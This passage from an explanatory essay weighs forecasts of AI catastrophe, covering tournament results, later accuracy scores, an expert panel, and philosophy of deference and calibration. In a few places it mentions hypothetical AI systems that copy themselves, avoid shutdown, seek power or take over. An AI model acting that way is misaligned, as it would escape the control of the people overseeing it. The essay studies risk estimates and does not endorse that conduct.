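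Years without a catastrophe will barely help to choose between the groups, as with the 10 percent and 1 percent forecasters. Even if no catastrophe occurs by 2050, that record would favor the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1.04.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

*The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the organizers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree on estimates. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite prizes for persuading others.

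One explanation is that the debate was not very good. A participant recalled that feedback from teammates often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another participant thought that written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

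Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they did not have to fear being proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. Their own forecasts are weaker evidence of bias than these overestimates, because anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for later.

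Participants who gave high probabilities for AI risk also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of each person's AI estimate reflects a general view of how fragile the world is. If that view is wrong, it counts as a personal error in the previous section's error model, and a long forecasting record on other subjects could help correct it.

The medians also depend on who took part. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. So the 12 percent median comes from a particular group of volunteers and may be quite different from the median for AI researchers in general.

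### Other published estimates

Hadshar compares the tournament with earlier estimates, most of them for slightly different events. Metaculus users gave a 3.99 percent chance to an AI failure that reduces the human population by more than a tenth by 2100. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported a 5 percent chance of superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100. Toby Ord gave a 10 percent chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2120. Fodor gave a much lower estimate of 0.0005 percent for extinction from AI by 2120.

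Joseph Carlsmith reached about 14 percent (13.5 before rounding) by multiplying the probabilities of four steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80 percent chance that there would be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that seek power in unintended ways, and a 65 percent chance that some of these systems would seek power on a scale that causes, say, over a trillion dollars of damage. Such damage could occur without killing a tenth of humanity, so his estimate is not directly comparable with the tournament's.

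A commenter on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* asked how to reconcile the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13 percent with a much higher one from Samotsvety, a forecasting group. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, provided no other catastrophe came first. Part of the difference might be that a takeover need not kill anyone. But another commenter said that Samotsvety and Metaculus had strong recent results and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He warned that this was a tiny sample and that the forecasters' social circles might influence their estimates. Even so, a government that listened only to forecasters with good records would have to decide which of them to believe.

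### Scores on 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, published in September 2025, reports the tournament's first scores. By the middle of that year, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

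Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they were no better than the trend rule.

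Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions concerned standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Another was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

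| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favors the AI experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between 2 and 4. If the four questions were independent, these factors would multiply to about 65. But all four outcomes depend largely on how fast language models improved after 2022, so together they may provide little more evidence than one of them alone. The results are fairly good evidence that the experts had a better idea than the superforecasters of how fast AI would improve, although the experts were also surprised.

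The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups' overall scores were so similar.

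### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The tournament did not help to choose between 10 percent and 1 percent, because the more accurate participants disagreed with each other about long-run risk. The institute divided the participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. It found that the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

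These results rule out a strong relation but not a weak one. If the calculation included all 169 participants and there were no relation, chance would produce a correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15 in 95 percent of samples. Luck also affects anyone's score on 38 questions. Suppose half of the variation in measured accuracy was luck and the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates was 0.2. The expected correlation in the data would then be only 0.14, and the observed correlation would be statistically significant less than half the time in a study of this size.

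Accuracy across all 38 questions was not associated with fear of catastrophe. A defender of the higher estimates could still cite the four AI questions as evidence that people who understood AI better also feared it more, although none of those questions was about whether AI would harm anybody. There is good reason to single them out because they are the closest to the subject, but choosing them after seeing the answers makes it easy to find a convenient pattern.

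The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave low estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 1.82 percent. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 3 percent, compared with 12 percent for all AI experts, but that fifth contained only five people. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members often discuss forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts.

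### Looking for a question that would settle it

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. All 22 participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. This is far worse than losing a tenth of humanity.

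The participants spent eight weeks reading, talking and forecasting. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time the skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of this change had little to do with the debate, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so poor communication was probably not the main reason for their disagreement.

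The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the catastrophe, usually ones that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant had forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart, and they expected the answer to narrow that gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5 percent.

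Participants could still expect some events to change their own forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative the better questions were to individuals. A concerned participant at 25 percent might have picked an event with a 20 percent chance that would lower her forecast to 6.2 percent if it happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it did not. A skeptic at 1 percent might have picked a different event, also with a 20 percent chance, that would raise his forecast to 3.37 percent if it happened and lower it to 0.41 percent if it did not. Most likely neither event would happen, and the two forecasts would end up further apart than they began.

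The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers were learning to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. The skeptics did not find theoretical arguments persuasive and wanted evidence of lethal new technologies or of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group expected to learn much from near-term economic effects or from progress in many AI abilities. So before the olympiad result and the other scores came in, people on both sides had said that results of roughly that kind would not change their estimates much.

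The two groups agreed more on longer timescales. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. They disagreed most about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

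### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, much less than people spent on the tournament. However, the institute can use LEAP to ask similar questions again as AI changes.

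So far its members have mostly raised their forecasts of AI's importance. In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the institute asked them to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

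The spring survey also asked forecasters to predict the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year ends, but in under three weeks the record rose by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

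LEAP members estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same threshold as in the tournament and asked for separate forecasts under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe by 2100 as 2 percent with slow progress and 10 percent with rapid progress. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08 percent and 1 percent.

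The median expert thus agrees with the 10 percent forecaster only when assuming rapid progress. An expert who gave rapid progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress a 75 percent chance would have an overall probability of 4 percent. LEAP recruited a different and broader set of experts than the tournament did, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

Superforecasters think smaller harms from AI are at least as likely as experts do. The institute asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert 62 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, so people may soon start to learn how good these forecasts were. But a catastrophe that killed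 a tenth of humanity would cause about 16 million times as many deaths as the 50 needed to count here.

### What do the errors about AI progress imply?

The superforecasters' low estimates depend on both how soon they expected advanced AI and how dangerous they thought it would be. The scores are evidence mainly about the first. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI able to replace all human labor cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, and 1 percent if AGI arrives by 2070.

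We can use these figures to calculate roughly how much their risk estimates should change if their AI timelines were too long. An overall risk of 0.225 percent implies a risk of about 0.11 percent without AGI by 2070. Keeping both conditional risks fixed and changing only the probability of AGI gives the following results.

| Probability of AGI by 2070 | Implied risk of extinction from AI by 2100 |
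|---|---|
| 13% | 0.225% |
| 50% | about 0.55% |
| 80% | about 0.82% |
| 100% | 1% |

LEAP's superforecasters now seem to expect AGI much sooner. Their median probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists is 80 percent, and if that happens, they think it as likely as not to happen by 2047. Together these figures suggest a probability of about 40 percent by 2047. The comparison with 2022 is loose because LEAP's definition covers only work that is mainly non-physical. The question is also about the panel's future opinion, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it presented the answers to an earlier question of this kind, which the institute corrected.

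Even if AGI by 2070 were certain, the calculation would raise the superforecasters' risk estimate only about fourfold. AI experts in the same survey gave a median of 2 percent for extinction by 2100, and 6 percent if AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' overall, and still six times as high when both assume AGI. Most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and neither the test scores nor the olympiad result provides evidence on that.

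A critic of the low estimates could reply that both errors may come from the same assumption. The institute found that skeptics in the 2023 study tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which made the rapid extinction of humanity seem unlikely to them. That assumption led to poor forecasts of AI progress, so anyone whose low estimate depends on it has a reason to be less confident. But it led to good forecasts on many of the other 38 questions, where predicting no change was hard to beat.

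Faster progress could also make some people less worried, depending on what the new systems turn out to do. The concerned group said they would lower their estimates if no one had found AI systems with abilities such as self-copying by 2030, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

The numbers are evidence that progress and catastrophe are largely separate questions. They justify raising low estimates that assumed slow progress. For extinction, the superforecasters' own figures support raising them by a factor of up to about four. If the 1 percent forecaster chose her number because she expected AI to improve slowly, she should raise it. If she expected rapid progress all along but thinks people would keep control of the systems, the scores give her no reason to change her estimate. The scores also don't confirm the 10 percent forecaster's estimate, even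 if she predicted every benchmark correctly.

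## How much weight should others give a calibrated forecaster's 10 percent?

Suppose an official has a credence of 1 percent in an AI catastrophe by 2100, and a forecaster with a well-calibrated record tells him that hers is 10 percent. He could adopt her number, ignore it or choose one in between. Critics think such forecasts deserve little or no weight in public policy, because a record on ordinary questions can't show that they are reliable. Defenders think a rough number from a skilled forecaster is better than none.

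### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, discuss human extinction, but most of what they say also applies to the death of a tenth of humanity. They know of only three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic.

The forecaster could argue inductively, from the frequency of similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as the similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, so the reference class problem is especially severe here.

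She could argue deductively from a theory. This partly works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to a loss of control.

That leaves subjective judgment, where the forecaster asks people to trust her because of her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with the example of someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should take this seriously, because being good at predicting elections is not evidence that someone can predict an alien landing.

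This reply assumes that an AI catastrophe is about as remote from a forecaster's usual questions as an alien landing is. The example makes that assumption look safer than it is, because the election forecaster offers no evidence. An AI forecaster usually gives reasons, and she may have a record of predicting how fast AI improves, which bears on the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that past skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of future skill. Neither side can currently test whether that skill extends to the step from advanced AI to mass death, so this remains a matter of judgment.

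Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy also depends on the political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using these forecasts. Someone who shares their premise could think 10 percent is a well-judged number and still deny that it entitles a government to restrict the release of AI models. A commenter on the essay asked whether the uncertainty also applies to their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, but this doesn't make their own estimate any more reliable.

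### Would a record show that someone exaggerates small risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even with suitable questions, scores could not reveal a forecaster who overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G, F would need on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

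These figures are so high because F and G answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1 percent. F's expected advantage on the logarithmic score is then 0.01²/4, or 0.000025 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference on one question is about 0.01/2, or 0.005. The number of questions needed for a 95 percent chance is roughly

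(1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² = 329², or about 108,000.

A test using the Brier score takes about 80,000 questions. Only one question in a hundred affects the result, so a tester who asked only about events with probabilities below 1 percent would need about 1,000.

Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives 1 percent to each of a series of independent events that have a one-in-a-million chance. After 300 questions on which nothing happens, the evidence favors, by about 20 to 1, a rival who said one in a million. If she had said 10 percent, about 30 questions would be enough. So we can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks from a record with enough questions about them, but we can't detect it in someone who exaggerates only the risk from AI.

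Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to report high numbers. Suppose a forecaster finds three estimates of the risk equally plausible: 0.1, 1 and 28.9 percent. Under a strictly proper rule, she expects to score best by reporting their mean, 10 percent, although the middle estimate is 1 percent. But she isn't inflating the risk, because coherence requires her credence to be the mean, and the mean is the right number for calculating expected deaths. The official should still ask how she reached it, because nearly all of her 10 percent comes from the highest estimate.

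Their worry about who makes these forecasts is harder to answer. People already alarmed about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers or forecasters. If election forecasters all favored incumbents, a few elections would expose the bias, but nothing similar would expose a shared bias about AI catastrophe.

### Calibration as a property of a policy

*Not Even Wrong*, an essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog, criticizes "P(doom)", a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity. The essay grants that a superforecaster's 17 percent for a ceasefire is useful, because she has said 17 percent about hundreds of other things and about 17 percent of them have happened. But calibration is a property of how she assigns numbers overall, not of any single number. She earned it on questions with short deadlines, similar past events and opportunities to correct her mistakes, and P(doom) has none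 of these.

The objection can't rest only on the fact that calibration is a property of a forecasting policy, because that is equally true of the ceasefire forecast, which the author accepts. It also depends on the claim that P(doom) lies outside the range in which anyone has tested the policy. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor assume about aliens and elections.

The Cosmos Institute essay also proposes that a useful probability is one that observation can correct. In 1662 John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong. Someone who gives doom 30 percent can claim to have been right whatever happens. If her number matches the real risk, the essay calls it a "Gettier probability", after cases in which a justified belief is true only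 by luck.

Reliabilists should take the charge of luck seriously, since Dunn introduced nearby possible situations to exclude lucky records. But a match would be lucky only if the forecaster's way of judging does not respond to how dangerous AI is, and her defenders would say that it does. The essay also goes too far in claiming that no outcome could settle a disagreement between forecasts of 95 and 50 percent. Surviving the century would be substantial evidence for the 50 percent forecast, favoring it by a factor of 10. The complaint is much fairer for forecasts of 10 and 1 percent, because survival would hardly favor one over the other.

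### What follows from refusing to give a number?

Scott Alexander defends probabilities for unrepeatable events in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), partly because they are clearer than words. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 percent chance of a Mars landing by 2050 than for a 25 percent chance, but an adviser could call either one "unlikely". He adds that a listener can't tell from a probability how much the person giving it knows. People should give heads 50 percent both for a fair coin and for a coin they think is biased in an unknown direction. Listeners who want to know how much evidence supports a forecast have to ask.

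Alexander's main example is an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety that Joe Biden has a 17 percent chance of being impeached. Over the long run, an oil trader who relied on the group's numbers would do better than one who picked numbers at random or always added five points to the group's. Alexander suggests that anyone with a metaphysical objection to calling the 17 percent a probability could call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. He then says that his own shmrobability of AI destroying humanity before 2100 is 20 percent.

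The oil trader benefits because he can use many forecasts on subjects where the group has a good record. Alexander does not show that his 20 percent would be useful in that way, and he concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him that such probabilities are legitimate in principle. They object to the quality of the AI forecasts and their use in policy, so a defense of probabilities for unique events does not answer their objection.

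Defenders can add that a forecast may be useful even if its probability is wrong. If the forecaster says which events would raise or lower her 10 percent, and by how much, the official learns which warning signs to watch for.

They can also argue that the official can't avoid using probabilities by refusing to state one. If he turns down emergency food stores that would cost a hundredth of the harm they would prevent, he acts as if his credence were below 1 percent, and if he builds them, he acts as if it were above 1 percent. The argument assumes that he decides only by comparing costs with expected benefits. Even then, his choice implies only that the number is above or below 1 percent, and it need not reveal what he believes. *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) distinguishes credences, which people use to make decisions, from the betting odds they would accept as a result.

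Some ways of deciding don't start from a probability. The Cosmos Institute essay recommends funding several approaches, starting with cheap and reversible measures, and requiring visible progress before spending more. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* proposes criticizing the options repeatedly and choosing the one that survives best. *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, by a defender of Bayesian reasoning, warns against always making up numbers and calculating with them. These procedures may well lead to better decisions than a calculation based on a bad number. But the official still has to judge which measures are cheap enough to be worth taking, and that depends on whether the risk is closer to 10 percent or to one in a million.

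### Treating someone as an expert

On the simplest philosophical account of deference, the official treats the forecaster as an expert about a catastrophe if he would adopt her credence, whatever it is, on learning it and nothing else. Until he hears from her, his own credence must then equal the average of the credences she might report, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will say 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that she will say 10 percent, his own credence must be 4.6 percent.

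In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call this kind of principle Reflection and argue that it is too strong, because an expert may doubt that she is the expert. Suppose the official decides to defer to whichever of two forecasters is the better judge, and neither is sure that she is the better one. If he learns that the better judge says 10 percent, he also learns who the better judge is. He can't adopt all of that forecaster's opinions, because he is now certain that she is the better judge and she still doubts it.

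They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring that she make your decisions using her opinions, rather than making them yourself using yours. For decisions that depend only on whether one proposition is true, this amounts to a condition called Simple Trust. If the official learns only that her credence in the proposition is at least some number t, his own should become at least t, and if he learns only that it is at most t, his should become at most t.

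The table gives an example in which he trusts her in this sense.

| Her forecast | Chance, in his view, that she gives it | His credence on hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 60 percent |

Before he hears from her, his credence is about 7.6 percent. It would rise to 24 percent if he learned only that she says at least 10 percent, and fall to 1.7 percent if he learned only that she says at most 10 percent. Both results satisfy the condition, as do those for every other threshold. But if she says exactly 10 percent, he will move to 6 percent, not 10. He can prefer her judgment to his own and still think that this particular number is somewhat high.

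Levinstein proved a theorem in 2019 that connects this kind of trust with accuracy, and Dorst and colleagues build on it. Under some technical conditions, the official trusts the forecaster about a proposition if and only if he expects her credence in it to be at least as accurate as his own on every strictly proper scoring rule. In the example, he expects a Brier score of about 0.040 for her and 0.070 for himself.

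A forecaster should not always defer to another just because he expects her to have a better Brier score. Suppose he expects her to say 50 percent a tenth of the time, and thinks the risk in those cases is 50 percent. The rest of the time he expects her to say 0, but thinks the risk is 0.1 percent. He then expects her to have a Brier score of 0.026, compared with 0.048 for himself. But if food stores cost a ten-thousandth of the harm they would prevent, he should not let her decide whether to build them. She would reject them whenever she says 0, although he thinks the risk is then ten times the threshold for building them.

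### A listener who has only a record on other questions

The official can't use the theorem to decide whom to trust, because he calculates the forecaster's expected accuracy from his own credences. He can also trust her on one subject without trusting her on another. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. To trust the forecaster about AI, the official has to believe that a catastrophe would be at least 10 percent likely if she said at least 10 percent, and similarly for other numbers. A record on elections and epidemics supports that belief only if the premises about transfer from test questions hold.

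He can allow for doubt about this by giving a probability c to her skill carrying over. Suppose that he would adopt her 10 percent if it does, and that otherwise her forecast tells him nothing and he keeps his 1 percent. His new credence is then

c × 0.10 + (1 − c) × 0.01.

This is 2.8 percent if c is 0.2, 5.5 percent if c is 0.5 and 8.2 percent if c is 0.8. Her record is a reason to choose a higher c than he would for a stranger, but it does not determine the value. The calculation assumes that c stays the same after he hears her answer. If he takes an answer so far from his own as a sign that she has made a mistake on this question, c should fall. And if another forecaster with an equally good record says 1 percent, the two records alone give him no reason to move toward 10 percent.

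### Allowing for a flawed argument

The same kind of average appears in work on reports that conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the proposition that the argument is sound, then

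P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations, any of which may fail. Suppose the theory has a 98 percent chance of being good enough, the model has a 93 percent chance if the theory is good enough, and the calculations have a 99 percent chance. The argument then has about a 90 percent chance of being sound. Such doubts are realistic, since hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, and roughly 11 percent of the statistical results checked in *Nature* and *British Medical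 Journal* papers contained errors. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that every argument is flawed.

Suppose an analyst argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 percent. The official gives her argument a 90 percent chance of being sound and would put the risk at 10 percent if it is not. His credence should be

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109,

which is about 1.1 percent. More than nine-tenths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The table compares this case with others, keeping the chance of a flaw at 10 percent.

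| Risk if the argument is sound | Overall risk if a flaw would leave 1 percent | Overall risk if a flaw would leave 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.19 percent | 1.09 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.1 percent | 10 percent |

Allowing for flaws therefore matters much more for very low estimates than for one of 10 percent. It also lowers very high estimates. But it doesn't show that 10 percent is right. Once the official allows for flaws in the 0.1 percent argument, his estimate depends mostly on what he would believe without that argument, and the 10 percent and 1 percent forecasters disagree about that.

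He should also ask whether the forecaster has already allowed for mistakes in her reasoning, or he may count the same doubt twice. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong, so a forecast that includes such an allowance is partly a guess. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values for this probability are rarely available, but they think crude ones are enough to show that some tiny estimates are not credible. This helps less when someone is choosing between 10 percent and 1 percent.

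### Giving a range

Some philosophers think vague evidence calls for an imprecise credence, which covers a range of numbers. Tang's *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* discusses an example from Scott Sturgeon, in which we know only that a box contains many balls and that between 80 and 90 percent of them are red. Sturgeon thinks our confidence in drawing a red ball should be exactly 80 to 90 percent, not a single number such as 85 percent. Similarly, the official might respond to the two forecasters with a credence of 1 to 10 percent.

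Tang doubts that reliabilists can explain what would justify a credence that is a range. A frequency is a single number, so it can never match a range exactly. If the frequency only has to fall within the range, a person who always answers "0 to 100 percent" is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything.

Measuring the accuracy of imprecise credences raises a similar problem. One proposal applies the Brier score to the top of the range if the event happens and to the bottom if it doesn't. A credence of 1 to 10 percent then scores as well as the 10 percent forecaster if there is a catastrophe and as well as the 1 percent forecaster if there is none, while 0 to 100 percent always gets a perfect score of 0. Adding a penalty for width doesn't solve the problem. A range of 10 to 90 percent scores 0.01 plus the penalty whatever happens, and a precise 50 percent scores 0.25. The size of the penalty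 therefore determines which is better, or whether they tie, regardless of the evidence. Tang cites Schoenfield's more general result that, on any acceptable numerical measure of accuracy, some precise credence does at least as well as any given imprecise one, whatever happens.

He suggests that reliabilists could instead accept indeterminate credences. On this view, the official's credence is a single number between 1 and 10 percent, but there is no fact about which one. It would be justified if the objective probability of a catastrophe, given the official's grounds, were indeterminate over the same range. That might be so if nothing settles which earlier technologies belong in the reference class for AI.

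A range can still guide decisions. Food stores that are worth building at any risk above 0.1 percent are worth building at every number from 1 to 10 percent. A precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 5 percent is justified at some of those numbers but not others. In such cases, *Should you go with your best guess?* allows people to choose on other grounds, such as moral constraints on what they may do. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that governments should prefer policies that suit many estimates of the risk and help even if the risk is negligible. But the official still has to decide where his range ends, because a range that extends down to one in a million no longer settles whether to build the food stores.
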